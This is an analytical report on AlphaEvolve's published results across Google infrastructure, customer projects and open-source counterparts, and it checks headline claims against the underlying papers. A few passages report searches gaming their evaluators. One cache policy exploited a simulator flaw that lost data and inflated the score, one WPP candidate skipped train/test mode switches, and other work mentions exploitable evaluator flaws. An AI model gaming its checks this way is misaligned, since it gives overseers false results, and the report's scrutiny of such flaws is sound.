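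The saving in engineers' time is less certain. The white paper reports that AlphaEvolve replaced several months of work with days of automated experiments, but Google DeepMind's original announcement refers to weeks of work.

A second kernel result from 2025 concerns FlashAttention, which handles the step in which a language model relates the parts of a text to one another. For one model that runs on graphics processors, AlphaEvolve edited low-level code that a compiler had generated and optimized. In benchmarks, the kernel became 32% faster ("up to 32.5%" in the announcement), and the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs became 15% faster. Google compared each version with the original on random inputs, and experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Google DeepMind doesn't report the whole model's speed or say that the new code went into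 use.

AlphaEvolve has since sped up encryption kernels on TPUs, and Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has tried it on kernels for a supercomputer.

### Circuits in Google's chips

Chip designers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog, and synthesis software turns the description into logic gates. In 2025, AlphaEvolve rewrote the description of an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices. It removed bits that the circuit didn't need, with the aim of reducing the circuit's area and power consumption. For example, the product of two 8-bit numbers always fits into 16 bits, so a circuit that carries 20 bits for it wastes four. TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip.

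However, Google DeepMind adds that the synthesis tools independently found the same improvement later in the design process. The finished chip would therefore probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's benefit was to give engineers the improvement earlier, in a form they could read.

The May 2026 post contains even less detail about the "counterintuitive" circuit that Dean describes. It doesn't give the reduction in area or power, or mention whether the synthesis tools would have found the improvement too. It also doesn't identify the chip. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) counts four new TPU systems in a single year, so "next-generation TPUs" could refer to several products. Google DeepMind also describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in TPU design, which is informative about Google's working methods but isn't a measurement.

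### Cache replacement policies

A cache is a small, fast memory in a processor that holds copies of data from the slower main memory. When the cache is full, a replacement policy determines what the processor discards to make room. The traditional policy, least recently used (LRU), discards whatever has gone unused for longest, which works badly for some programs. For example, if a cache holds three items and a program keeps reading A, B, C and D in turn, LRU always discards the item that the program will read next, so every read goes to main memory. A policy that kept A and B in the cache would avoid half the trips.

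*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly describes the work behind the May post's claim about cache policies. AlphaEvolve wrote policies for ChampSim, a public processor simulator, and the score depended on how many instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle. The workloads were 11 public recordings of programs running in Google's data centres.

In two days, the search produced a policy that made the processor 8.2% faster than LRU. The best earlier policy for these workloads, SHiP, was 2.9% faster than LRU, and the difference is the 5.3% in the paper's summary. These figures are for a processor that also loads some data in advance. Without advance loading, the gains over LRU were 6.1% for the new policy and 3.0% for SHiP. A separate four-day search reached only 5.4% with advance loading, so a longer search doesn't guarantee a better policy.

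The winning policy is similar in design to SHiP, which uses the instruction that requested a piece of data to predict whether the program will need that data again. SHiP normally updates its predictions when it discards data, based on whether anything had used that data. The evolved policy updates its predictions at every access, so it adapts sooner.

*MOSAIC* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its own searches for cache policies, where language models' proposals increasingly resembled established policies. Neither longer searches nor stronger models eliminated this pattern. The two-day policy shows that a variation on a known design can still bring a considerable gain.

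The comparison between two days and months has weaker support. The May post contrasts the search with work that "previously required" months, but Gupta and colleagues only estimate that designing such a policy by hand would take that long. They have better evidence for SPEC 2006, an older set of test programs, on which AlphaEvolve took 18 days to beat the previous best policy by 0.9%. The search made progress three to five times as fast as the people who designed earlier policies, based on their own estimates of how long their work had taken. The two days also exclude the time people spent building the evaluator, checking that the policies were practical in hardware, and finding out which changes had helped.

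The search and the final test used the same 11 workloads, although the test runs were longer, so the result doesn't show how the policy would perform on other programs. Policies can transfer badly. For example, Mockingjay, the policy the search started from, was the previous best on SPEC 2006 but was 9.5% slower than LRU on Google's workloads.

An earlier search also exploited a flaw in the simulator. One policy appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4% because it sometimes skipped the cache when the processor wrote data. ChampSim can't handle this and lost the data, so the simulated processor did less work and looked faster. The simulator checks for this case, but compiling it to run at full speed removes the check.

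The post lists the result under infrastructure, but the evidence comes from a simulator. Neither the paper nor the post reports a real processor using any of these policies.

### Writing less to storage in Spanner

Spanner is a database that Google runs across many machines. It stores data in a log-structured merge tree, a design that makes writing fast. The database collects new entries in memory. When it has enough, it sorts them and writes them to storage as a file, which it never edits. To update a record, it writes a new version to a later file and leaves the old one in place. Reading a record can therefore mean searching several files. To limit this, the database regularly merges files and drops outdated versions, a process called compaction.

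Every merge rewrites existing data. Suppose users add 16 GB of new records, which the database first writes to files of 1 GB each. Merging every four files into one 4 GB file writes all 16 GB a second time, and merging the four resulting files into one 16 GB file writes it a third time. The database has then written 48 GB to store 16 GB of new data, so the write amplification is 3.

The database could instead wait until it had 16 small files and merge them all at once. It would then write only 32 GB, a write amplification of 2. But just before the merge, finding a record could mean searching 15 files, compared with six under the first plan. Outdated versions would also take up space for longer.

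AlphaEvolve refined Spanner's compaction heuristics, the rules that govern these merges, and Google DeepMind reports that write amplification fell by 20%. In the example, that would reduce it from 3 to 2.4. The post doesn't describe the new rules or give figures for reading speed or storage space. The easiest way to write less is to merge less often, which can slow reading and use more storage. Better rules could partly avoid this trade-off, for instance by first merging the files with the most outdated versions. Google is unlikely to have kept a change that made its main database noticeably slower, but a slight slowdown or some extra storage use is possible.

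### Smaller programs

A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. In doing so, it decides which function calls to replace with a copy of the function's code, which is called inlining. If only one place in a program calls a function, inlining makes the program smaller, because the compiler can then delete the original function and the instructions for calling it. If 50 places call it, inlining creates 50 copies, but each copy may let the compiler simplify the surrounding code, so the effect on size is hard to predict.

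In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write inlining rules for LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler system. They started from a rule that never inlines anything and scored each rule by the size of one of Google's search programs when compiled with it. After a day and a half, the program was 5.23% smaller than with LLVM's own rules, which engineers had refined over decades. The average reduction across more than ten of Google's production programs was 8.79%, which is presumably the "nearly 9%" in the May 2026 post.

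Most of this saving wasn't new to Google. Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, had already replaced LLVM's inlining rules with a neural network and made programs up to 7% smaller. In the test on production programs, the network that Google was using at the time achieved 8.52%. Compared with that network, the evolved rules make programs only about 0.3% smaller:

1 − (1 − 0.0879) ÷ (1 − 0.0852) ≈ 0.003

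*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), presented in an October 2025 talk, listed Chrome on mobile devices and the Google Search app for Android among the products that use the network. Products like these already had nearly all of the 9%. The network was about two years old, and a retrained one might have done better.

The evolved rules also have the advantage of being ordinary code, which engineers can maintain without building a neural network into the compiler. They are 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's rules, though Chen and colleagues caution that rules that had to balance size against speed might be longer. Bad rules can make a program larger or slower but not incorrect, because the compiler separately checks that each inlining is allowed.

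Speed was harder to improve than size. The test program was Clang, LLVM's compiler for languages such as C++. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled at rules that made Clang about 2.4% slower than LLVM's own rules did. Gemini 3 Pro, starting from scratch, at best matched LLVM's rules. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the best program from the earlier search, it found rules that made Clang 0.61% faster.

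### What a measurement in daily use adds

A gain on a benchmark can shrink or disappear in production. Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-PROPELLER*, used AlphaEvolve to improve the order of a program's code in memory. The processor spends less time waiting for instructions when code that runs in sequence is stored close together. The new ordering made Clang 1.6% faster than the best existing method did. The same settings made no difference to Google Search. After the researchers tuned the settings for Search, it ran 0.23% faster than with the method Google was already using.

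Production use also shows whether a gain lasts as the software changes. Chen and colleagues approximated this test by applying their best inlining rules to four monthly versions of the search program. The rules reduced the program's size by 5.75% to 5.95%, depending on the version.

Faults can also appear in production. In *ECO*, Lin, Maas and colleagues describe another AI system at Google, which finds slow code, rewrites it and monitors the result after deployment. By the time of their 2026 conference paper, ECO had made more than 6,400 changes to production code, and 0.5% of them had led Google to reverse something. The changes saved the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores.

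Production measurements can mislead when other things change at the same time. If Google introduced a new rule everywhere in March and compared April with February, a shift in the workload could look like an improvement. A fair test runs the old and new versions at the same time on similar machines. Since Google moved all its data centres to the new scheduling rule, it must have measured the 0.7% during a gradual rollout, by comparing periods before and after the change, or by simulating the old rule, but it doesn't say which.

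To check such a figure, an outsider would need to know the period, the workload, the comparison group and any side effects. Google has published only some of this:

| Result | Workload | Compared with | Evidence from daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, 0.7% of capacity | All Google data centres | Previous rule | Measured after introduction; period not given |
| Matrix kernel, 23% faster | Shapes from actual users | Experts' rule | In production; training time down 1% |
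| Attention kernel, 32% faster | One model on graphics processors | Compiler's output | None reported |
| Cache policy, 5.3% gain | 11 recorded workloads | SHiP | None; simulator only |
| Spanner, 20% less write amplification | Not given | Not given | Implied; period not given |
| Inlining, programs 8.79% smaller | More than ten production programs | LLVM's rules | Real programs, but use of the rules not reported |
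| Code order, 0.23% faster | Google Search | Method already in use | Reported for production; period not given |

Program size is the easiest of these to measure, because compiling the same code twice with different rules gives an exact comparison. Outsiders can't compile Google's private code, but they could test the inlining rules on open-source programs, since the researchers published the rules in their paper.

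### How much a faster kernel can save

Google DeepMind presents the matrix kernel as a case of Gemini optimizing its own training. The two published figures, 23% and 1%, allow a rough estimate of how far improvements to this kernel could go. If a kernel takes up a share f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, then:

saving in total time = f × (1 − 1/s)

If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel's running time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%. Total training time fell by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up about 1 ÷ 18.7, or 5.3%, of the original training time. The 1% is probably rounded, so the true share could be from about 3% to 8%.

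The saving can never exceed that share, even if the kernel takes no time at all. Each further 23% speedup also saves less than the one before:

| Successive 23% speedups of the kernel | Total training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 4.7% |
| No limit | 5.3% |

*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that write kernels for TPUs. According to *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026), Google's agents made eight production kernels 2.32 times as fast on average as the versions people had written. On a set of 50 benchmark tasks, the average speedup was 1.58 times. If a kernel takes up 5.3% of training time, making it 2.32 times as fast saves about 3% of the total, and no speedup of that kernel can save more than 5.3%.

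The limit applies to one kernel, and engineers can improve others. If ten parts of the training process each took 5% of the time, making all of them 23% faster would cut total training time by about 9%. To save much more, AlphaEvolve would have to find large improvements in most of the process.

### Whether the gains compound

Dean calls the new circuit an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The idea is that AI can speed up its own development. Better chips and faster kernels let Google train a stronger model for the same money, and that model can then find further improvements. Gains in different parts of the process also multiply. If chips, kernels and compilers each became 5% faster in one round, a training run that depended on all three would take about 14% less time.

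The search for faster inlining rules is a small example of such a chain. Gemini 3 Pro beat LLVM's rules only by building on a program that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written.

Savings in engineers' time may matter even more, because an engineer who finishes one kernel in days can move on to the next, and the limit on a single kernel doesn't apply. Other AI tools also save engineers' time. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026) report in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* that AI made it six times faster to move Google's code from TensorFlow, an older machine learning framework, to JAX, which Gemini is built on.

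The engineers who do this work usually describe it more modestly, as a way to cut operating costs. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues argue that gains of 0.23% to 1.6% are valuable to a company with very large data centres. Meta's AI agents are part of its "Capacity Efficiency" programme, which has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power (Meta, 2026). The agents can cut the time it takes to investigate a performance problem from about ten hours to 30 minutes. They also catch new code that slows Meta's systems. Catching such code keeps the systems from getting worse, so the gains from it don't build on one another.

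Several of Google's results also fit a pattern of diminishing returns. An earlier tool for ordering code, built without AlphaEvolve, had already made Clang 7.3% faster, and AlphaEvolve added 1.6%. The neural network had already achieved most of the reduction in program size. Gupta and colleagues note that new cache policies win by small and shrinking margins. In the 2025 talk, Chen and colleagues called it an open question how far AlphaEvolve can improve compiler rules.

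The published evidence fits the second view better. AlphaEvolve helps Google train the models it runs on, so the loop exists, but the only measured effect on training is the 1% reduction in training time reported in 2025. If each new model cut training time by another 1%, ten generations would cut it by less than 10%. For progress to accelerate, each generation would have to save more than the last or considerably speed up the development of the next model.

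The 2026 figures on engineers' time cover individual tasks, so they don't show whether AI research as a whole has sped up. The formula for kernels also applies to people's work. If moving code to JAX took 10% of a team's time, doing it six times faster would save the team about 8% of its time. A better test would be to track how long each new version of Gemini takes to develop and how much of the work people still do. Google hasn't published those figures for AlphaEvolve's first year.

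## Results from companies and laboratories that used the service

Google Cloud's customers have tried AlphaEvolve on warehouse routes, payment models, molecular simulations and demand forecasts. Only FM Logistic and PacBio, which ships the improved software with its sequencing machines, clearly have the result in daily use, while most of the others describe tests.

### A warehouse in Poland

FM Logistic's warehouse in Poland covers the area of eight football fields and has more than 17,700 locations from which workers collect goods for online orders. Up to several dozen operators per shift drive electric trucks between these locations, day and night. Each tour serves several orders, and FM Logistic (2026) describes the task as forming groups of 16 orders so that the trucks travel as little as possible. The result concerns only travel inside the warehouse, not road deliveries.

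Grouping orders is hard because a first group that looks good can leave orders that combine poorly. Suppose four orders lie along one aisle, 10, 50, 60 and 100 metres from the start, and a truck can take two at a time. If the truck first collects the two closest together, at 50 and 60 metres, that round trip is 120 metres and the trip for the other two is 200, for a total of 320. Pairing 10 with 50 and 60 with 100 reduces the total to 300 metres.

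FM Logistic's existing program built its groups step by step, always choosing what looked best at that moment. The company had written it in-house and had already shortened its routes considerably, according to the Trans.info trade press report *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve 'global first'*. AlphaEvolve used this program as its starting point, and it was also the baseline for measuring improvement.

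The evaluator tested each candidate program on 60 real tours, a little over an hour of the warehouse's work, and scored it by the average distance travelled per item picked. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria list penalties for overloading a truck, leaving out waiting orders, assigning the same box twice, serving newer orders before older ones, and taking too long to compute. Without these penalties, a program could have improved its score by never collecting the most distant orders.

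The old program started a tour from the location shared by the most orders, whereas the winning program looks for areas where many of the items lie close together. It then adds orders in two stages to keep the calculation fast enough for live use. A quick filter removes orders that don't suit the route, and a precise simulation of the distance picks the best of the rest. If the program can't fill a truck efficiently, it puts the orders back in the pool for a later tour. In the aisle example, the orders at 10 and 100 metres could wait to be grouped with closer orders, although the penalty for delaying older orders limits how long.

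FM Logistic reports that the new program cut the distance trucks travel by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. These figures imply that the trucks previously covered about 144,000 kilometres a year (15,000 ÷ 0.104), or roughly 395 a day, of which the program saves about 41.

The annual saving must be a projection, because FM Logistic adopted the program in early 2026 and the figure was public by March. Trans.info attributes the gain to the program now in use, but also describes a simulated warehouse in which the company checked each proposal. None of the accounts gives the distances driven before and after the change, or mentions a test on other days' orders, so some of the 10.4% could be specific to the 60 tours. The most convincing check would be to run both programs on the same several weeks of orders, because distance per item also changes with what customers buy.

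### Faster training and simulation

Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training throughput of one of its largest transformer models, so the model processes twice as much data in the same time. Klarna says the model's quality also improved. AlphaEvolve's search covered nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks.

Google Cloud's *Rex Lin*, a conference profile of the data scientist who led the project, mentions "production determinism constraints". Training is deterministic if repeating it with the same data produces exactly the same model. This rules out some easy ways to save time, such as letting chips add numbers in any order, which is often faster. Computers round after each addition, so the order affects the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Doubling the speed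 is more impressive under this restriction than without it. However, the profile and Google's posts don't define model quality or confirm that Klarna now trains its production models this way.

Schrödinger's case has more technical detail. The company trains neural networks to predict the forces between atoms, using accurate but slow quantum calculations as examples. Electrical forces act over long distances, and chemists commonly calculate them by Ewald summation, which splits the total into a short-range part and a smooth long-range part. Schrödinger's code did this in simple loops. AlphaEvolve replaced the loops with matrix multiplications that process many terms at once.

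The calculation became about 3.8 times as fast, as its score, the inverse of the running time, rose from 7.9 to nearly 30. Candidates also had to pass correctness tests, including some on disordered water. At first only 40 of 5,000 candidates were both correct and faster than the original, but the share later exceeded 60%. Once the search had a working version that used matrix multiplication, most small edits to it would still have been faster than the original loops.

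Sanu and Nawalgaria report a fourfold speedup for training and using the models as a whole. That is possible only if the Ewald summation took nearly all of the time or if other parts got faster too. If it took 80% of the time, making it 3.8 times as fast would make the whole model only about 2.4 times as fast. Schrödinger had identified another slow step, listing each atom's neighbours, but Sanu and Nawalgaria give no separate figure for it.

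The simple loops were also a fairly weak baseline. Schrödinger plans to use AlphaEvolve next on custom code for graphics processors, where the baseline would be code that experts have tuned by hand. Gabriel Marques of Schrödinger expects faster models to let companies screen molecules "in days rather than months". A fourfold speedup would cut three months to about three weeks.

Substrate, a chipmaking company, sped up software that simulates how a circuit pattern will print on a silicon wafer. In its posts, Google calls the gain "multi-fold", which could mean a factor of two or ten, and says it allows much larger simulations.

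Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected AlphaEvolve to Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach a billion billion calculations per second. Gemini, running in Google's cloud, wrote kernels, and Frontier compiled them, ran them on its graphics processors and checked their numerical accuracy. The kernels mix number formats of different precision, and less precise numbers are faster to process but add rounding errors, so selecting for speed alone would have favored inaccurate kernels. The laboratory reports new kinds of implementation but does not report a speedup. Oscar Hernandez Mendoza, a computer scientist at the laboratory, calls the work "an encouraging first step".

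### Advertising, demand and inventories

The advertising group WPP has published the fullest set of results, including some failures. Its prediction model sorts campaigns into high, average and low performers. By the time WPP's researchers started using AlphaEvolve, weeks of manual work improved the model by less than 1%.

The researchers chose the F1 score as the target, which penalizes both wrong picks and missed cases. Most campaigns are average, so a model could reach high accuracy by labelling almost all of them average. They averaged the F1 scores for the three classes, which gives the rarer high and low performers equal weight.

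WPP Research's *AlphaEvolve Pod*, the technical report, describes searches of up to 1,000 candidates on synthetic data sets of varying difficulty. The researchers selected three programs and also tested them on records of real campaigns:

| Model | Synthetic set used in its search | Average F1, real campaigns | Accuracy, real campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 63.0% | 72.0% |
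| Centroid_Loss | Medium | 71.0% | 77.1% |
| Cross_Modal_Attn | Medium | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| Focal_Loss | Hard | 57.4% | 57.8% |

Two of the programs improved results on real campaigns even though their searches had used synthetic data, which is good evidence that the gains generalize. Focal_Loss did far worse than the original model. It had adapted to the hard data set, where it identified some high performers and some low performers and the original identified none.

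WPP Research's *Cracking the Code of Campaign Success with Google's AlphaEvolve Agent*, a version for general readers, claims that all three programs consistently beat the original on synthetic and real data, but the table in WPP's technical report contradicts this.

The headline gain of 10%, or 5–10% in the July version, is also hard to match to the figures in the technical report. The best accuracy gain on real campaigns was 5.4 percentage points, or 7.5% relative to the original. Some relative gains in average F1 on synthetic data are closer to 10%. Centroid_Loss raised average F1 from 78.4% to 85.9% on the medium set, a relative gain of 9.6%, and Cross_Modal_Attn raised it from 30.3% to 33.3% on the hard set, a relative gain of 9.9%.

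A second WPP model recommends how to complete a partly planned campaign. The researchers scored it only on synthetic data, where they knew which campaigns would do well. Its score rose on all five data sets when both models were evolved.

Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, tested AlphaEvolve on demand forecasts and production planning. Khan (2026), in *How Kinaxis is using AI to build better supply chain software*, calls the work early research. The main measure for forecasts was:

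WMAPE = sum of |forecast − actual demand| ÷ sum of actual demand

On data that the search had not used, this error fell 9.2%, from 0.502 to 0.456, so the misses added up to about 46% of demand instead of 50%. The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight, fell 22.6%, so the new program must have avoided some of the largest misses. Running time fell from 15.87 seconds to 1.50 seconds.

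Much of the speedup came from simplifying the program. The old version predicted demand one period at a time and fed each forecast into the next. The new one fills in the unknown future values with a recent average, calculates everything in one pass and uses a single small model instead of combining several.

Some quantities in the planning problem must be whole numbers, which makes it slow to solve. Kinaxis first solves an easier version that allows fractions, uses the answer to decide which whole-number variables to drop, and then solves the smaller problem. The seed program marked for removal every variable whose value passed a fixed threshold. The evolved program ranks the variables by their values and their effect on the plan's objective, then removes only a limited number in each round. In early tests, it was nearly five times as fast as solving the full problem and about twice as fast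 as Kinaxis's own tuned method, with plans of similar quality.

Coolblue, an online retailer, used AlphaEvolve to reduce the error in its 28-day demand forecast by more than 5% compared with its production system, after testing only 200 candidate programs. The score for each candidate combined its performance over the first 7 days with its performance over the full 28. It also heavily penalized forecasts that were too low, since these would leave the company short of stock.

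BASF used AlphaEvolve to develop a program that imitates planners in its agricultural business, which has 180 production sites and more than 5,000 value chains. Turning ingredients into products there can take up to two years. The seed program used standard rules to convert demand forecasts into production schedules. AlphaEvolve changed these rules to reproduce three years of actual stock levels and production. For example, the evolved program combines small production runs and keeps extra stock when demand is volatile.

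*How BASF manages thousands of supply chain decisions with AlphaEvolve's agentic algorithms* (Priese and Nawalgaria, 2026) reports a more than 80% improvement in accuracy over the seed program. For example, if the simulated stock had been off by 50%, it would now be off by less than 10%. The seed program was an easy baseline because it didn't coordinate decisions across the network. The result also covers only the value chain BASF tested. Even a program with a perfect score would copy the planners' mistakes. BASF hopes to use such a model to try out better decisions, but matching past decisions doesn't show that it can predict the effects of new ones.

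The July announcement also includes work by researchers at Old Dominion University, who used AlphaEvolve to model death rates. They say it rediscovered a formula from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The researchers may not have given it the literature, but Gemini's training data very probably included the formula, which weakens the claim.

### From a benchmark to the whole product

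JetBrains makes software for writing code. When a programmer opens a project, the software builds an index so that search, navigation and code completion work quickly. The company used AlphaEvolve to improve the index's B-tree, a data structure that keeps entries sorted and easy to find. Its engineers had already spent years optimizing this code.

The evaluator timed how long each program took to read and write synthetic data, and unit tests rejected incorrect programs. Most searches with more than 50 candidates improved the score by 15–20%. JetBrains then tested five programs in its full software on a sample project, which the original program had indexed in 17.4 ± 0.5 seconds. Two of the five were faster by a statistically significant margin, and the best took 16.6 ± 0.2 seconds, about 4.6% less. Another program that had done well on the synthetic test took 17.5 seconds.

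The loss is unsurprising because indexing also involves work that the B-tree doesn't affect. JetBrains' *How We Use AlphaEvolve to Make Complex IDE Algorithms Faster* (2026) reports both figures and says the company still has to check whether users benefit. In their July announcement, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius present the synthetic result as an improvement of "over 15–20%" in the software's overall performance. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* describes the result as faster code completion, which JetBrains didn't measure.

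The descriptions of other results changed in similar ways. The July post mentions gains of more than 22% in Kinaxis's "key forecasting accuracy metrics", but the measure Kinaxis treats as the main one improved by 9.2%. The post also says that BASF improved its "existing planning and forecasting models" by over 80%, but that improvement was measured against the seed.

| Organization | Headline figure from Google | More detailed result | Stage |
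|---|---|---|---|
| FM Logistic | 10.4% better routing | Distance compared with its own earlier program | In production |
| Klarna | Training speed doubled | Quality measure not given | Production use not confirmed |
| Schrödinger | About 4 times faster | Ewald summation about 3.8 times faster | Production use not confirmed |
| Substrate | "Multi-fold" speedup | No figure | Used for larger simulations |
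| WPP | 10% in May, 5–10% in July | Accuracy on real campaigns up from 72% to 77% | Tested on past campaigns |
| Kinaxis | Over 22% better forecasts | Main error measure down 9.2% | Early research |
| JetBrains | Over 15–20% better performance | Indexing of one project 4.6% faster | Tested in modified software |
| Coolblue | Forecast error down over 5% | Compared with its production forecast | Production use not confirmed |
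| BASF | Over 80% improvement | Compared with a simple seed | Early test |
| Oak Ridge | None | No speedup reported | Early test |

### Successes without a count of attempts

These reports are worth taking seriously because the tasks were real and several baselines were strong. FM Logistic, JetBrains and WPP had all worked on their programs for a long time and found further gains difficult. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains argues that AlphaEvolve makes it routine to test optimizations that previously took too long to explore. Google's Pushmeet Kohli goes further and calls such systems a "discovery engine".

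In its July announcement, Google presents 16 organizations, 11 of them with a numerical gain, but doesn't say how many took part in the early access programme. The success rate is therefore unknown, since 16 successes would be 80% of 20 participants but only 8% of 200. Neither Google nor the companies have much reason to publicize unsuccessful attempts.

Four early customers, FM Logistic, BASF, JetBrains and WPP, also had help from Google Cloud's AI for Science team, whose members are credited by name in all four projects. A company that signs up now can use Google's documentation and examples, but may get weaker results without the team's help.

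InfoQ notes that all the performance figures come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. It also quotes software developers who doubt that the method suits ordinary business programs, which often have no clear measure of success. One of them attributes the published results mostly to "very well designed environments" for the search. FM Logistic's list of penalties and WPP's mistakes support this view. In one WPP search, a candidate scored well because it lacked the commands that switch a neural network from training to testing, which made its test result invalid. In another, the researchers' own code did not release memory after each test, and the experiment eventually crashed.

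Few failures have been published, but the slides from the October 2025 compiler talk (LLVM, 2025) include some modest results. Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve to write rules for deciding which values a program should keep in the processor's fastest storage. Its first rule made Google Search 0.55% slower, and further work reduced the slowdown to 0.15%. AlphaEvolve's solution to a contest problem about dividing AI models among chips placed fourth when compared with those of 20 teams.

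The customer reports also mostly lack a comparison with conventional optimization software. FICO, which sells such software, worked with the Zuse Institute Berlin to try its Xpress solver on some of the mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's white paper, and reports better results than AlphaEvolve's on several of them. FICO has a commercial interest in this comparison, and it didn't test any of the customers' tasks. But a company whose problem can be written as equations should try such a solver first. Kinaxis's planning test did include one, since both the seed program and the evolved program used the commercial solver Gurobi.

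### What a search costs

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all Google Cloud customers in July but did not give a price in its announcement, as InfoQ also notes. None of the customers has published what it spent.

Part of the cost depends on the evaluator, which runs on machines the customer owns or rents. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve for HPC use cases* describes a setup for demanding tests, in which each candidate runs as a separate job on powerful rented machines. If every test took ten minutes on one machine, Coolblue's 200 candidates would need about 33 machine-hours, WPP's 1,000 about 167 and Klarna's 6,000 about 1,000. Testing several candidates at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total machine-hours.

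Customers may also need larger machines than the seed program requires. WPP found that evolved networks could need more memory than the original, and that running out of memory stalled the search. Customers' specialists also have to spend time writing the evaluator, inspecting the candidates and testing the winning one in the full product.

Companies that want to avoid Google's service can use OpenEvolve, the open-source counterpart, but they still have to pay for the language model and the tests.

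## What produces the gains: the language model, the search or the people who set it up

Anyone choosing between AlphaEvolve and a free alternative needs to know what its results depend on. The language model might be strong enough to find the same improvements if it is simply prompted many times. The evolutionary search might reach programs that the model wouldn't write in a single answer. The gains might also depend largely on the people who choose the problem, write the evaluator and supply hints. All three explanations can be partly true, and several groups have tried to separate them by changing one part of the set-up and keeping the rest.

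### Removing one component at a time

Novikov and colleagues did this for AlphaEvolve in the 2025 white paper, using two mathematical tasks. One was finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. The other was the kissing number problem, which asks how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. Mathematicians also study it in more than three dimensions.

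| Component removed | What AlphaEvolve did instead | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both |
| Background knowledge | Left it out of the prompts | Both |
| Evolving instructions | Worked without them | Matrix multiplication |
| Editing of the whole file | Changed only the loss function | Matrix multiplication |
| Strong language models | Used a single small model | Matrix multiplication |

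The researchers ran each version three times and plotted the average score against the computing budget. Removing any of the components they tested made the results worse. They call each difference significant but show the differences only as curves on a combined scale, without numbers, so it is hard to tell how much each component contributes.

In the version without evolution, no improvement could build on an earlier one. AlphaEvolve's changes to the matrix multiplication program took 15 edits, which a model starting afresh would have had to make in a single answer. This is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps. It doesn't show that the islands and the grid help, because no version removed only the islands and the grid while keeping the earlier programs. A plain list of recent programs might have worked just as well.

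### Open-source counterparts

In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, advised scepticism about systems like AlphaEvolve until a broader community had tested them. AlphaEvolve's code is private, so outsiders have mostly tested similar open-source systems.

| System | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Follows AlphaEvolve's published design |
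| ShinkaEvolve | Rejects candidates that are too similar to earlier ones and learns which language model to call |
| CodeEvolve | Switches between refining good programs and exploring with new instructions |
| EvoX | Also evolves its rule for choosing which programs to build on |
| ThetaEvolve | Keeps training the language model during the search |

In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) compared their system with AlphaEvolve's published results on nine problems. CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five and set new records on two, including packing 32 circles into a square. It did clearly worse on two inequalities from mathematical analysis.

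The CodeEvolve researchers compared their system with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, giving all three the same language model and budget. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of the nine problems. The researchers then replaced Google's Gemini 2.5 models with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. CodeEvolve still beat AlphaEvolve's published score on both problems about packing circles into a square, at roughly a tenth of the cost of using leading commercial models. When the researchers removed components from CodeEvolve, they found that the results depended on the combination and that no single component was enough.

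### Why published scores are a weak baseline

The result of five out of nine is weaker evidence about the two search methods than it appears, because CodeEvolve used Gemini 2.5, while the white paper's results came from Gemini 2.0. Google DeepMind also hasn't published what resources AlphaEvolve used on each problem.

The budget matters because more attempts produce a better best result even if the method is no better. Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching a record. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

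1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 15 attempts, this is about 54%. With 100, it is over 99%.

Later systems can also benefit from knowing the score to beat. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles gives the best known sum of the radii as 2.635. AlphaEvolve set that record, so it couldn't have had the figure as a target beforehand. The prompt also suggests placing larger circles in the middle and names a suitable software library. AlphaEvolve's own searches for small Nikodym sets improved as soon as researchers revealed what size was possible, which suggests that a target can help considerably.

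Some differences are very small. ShinkaEvolve has reached 2.63598 on the circle problem, about 0.005% above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. That gain could come from more precise numerical adjustment of the same arrangement. Faulty evaluators can also distort comparisons. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDiscover* that they found and corrected exploitable flaws in several evaluators from earlier work while testing their own system.

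### Evolution compared with repeated sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) avoided most of these problems by giving every method the same prompts, the same Gemini 2.5 models and $20 to spend per problem. It tested ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper.

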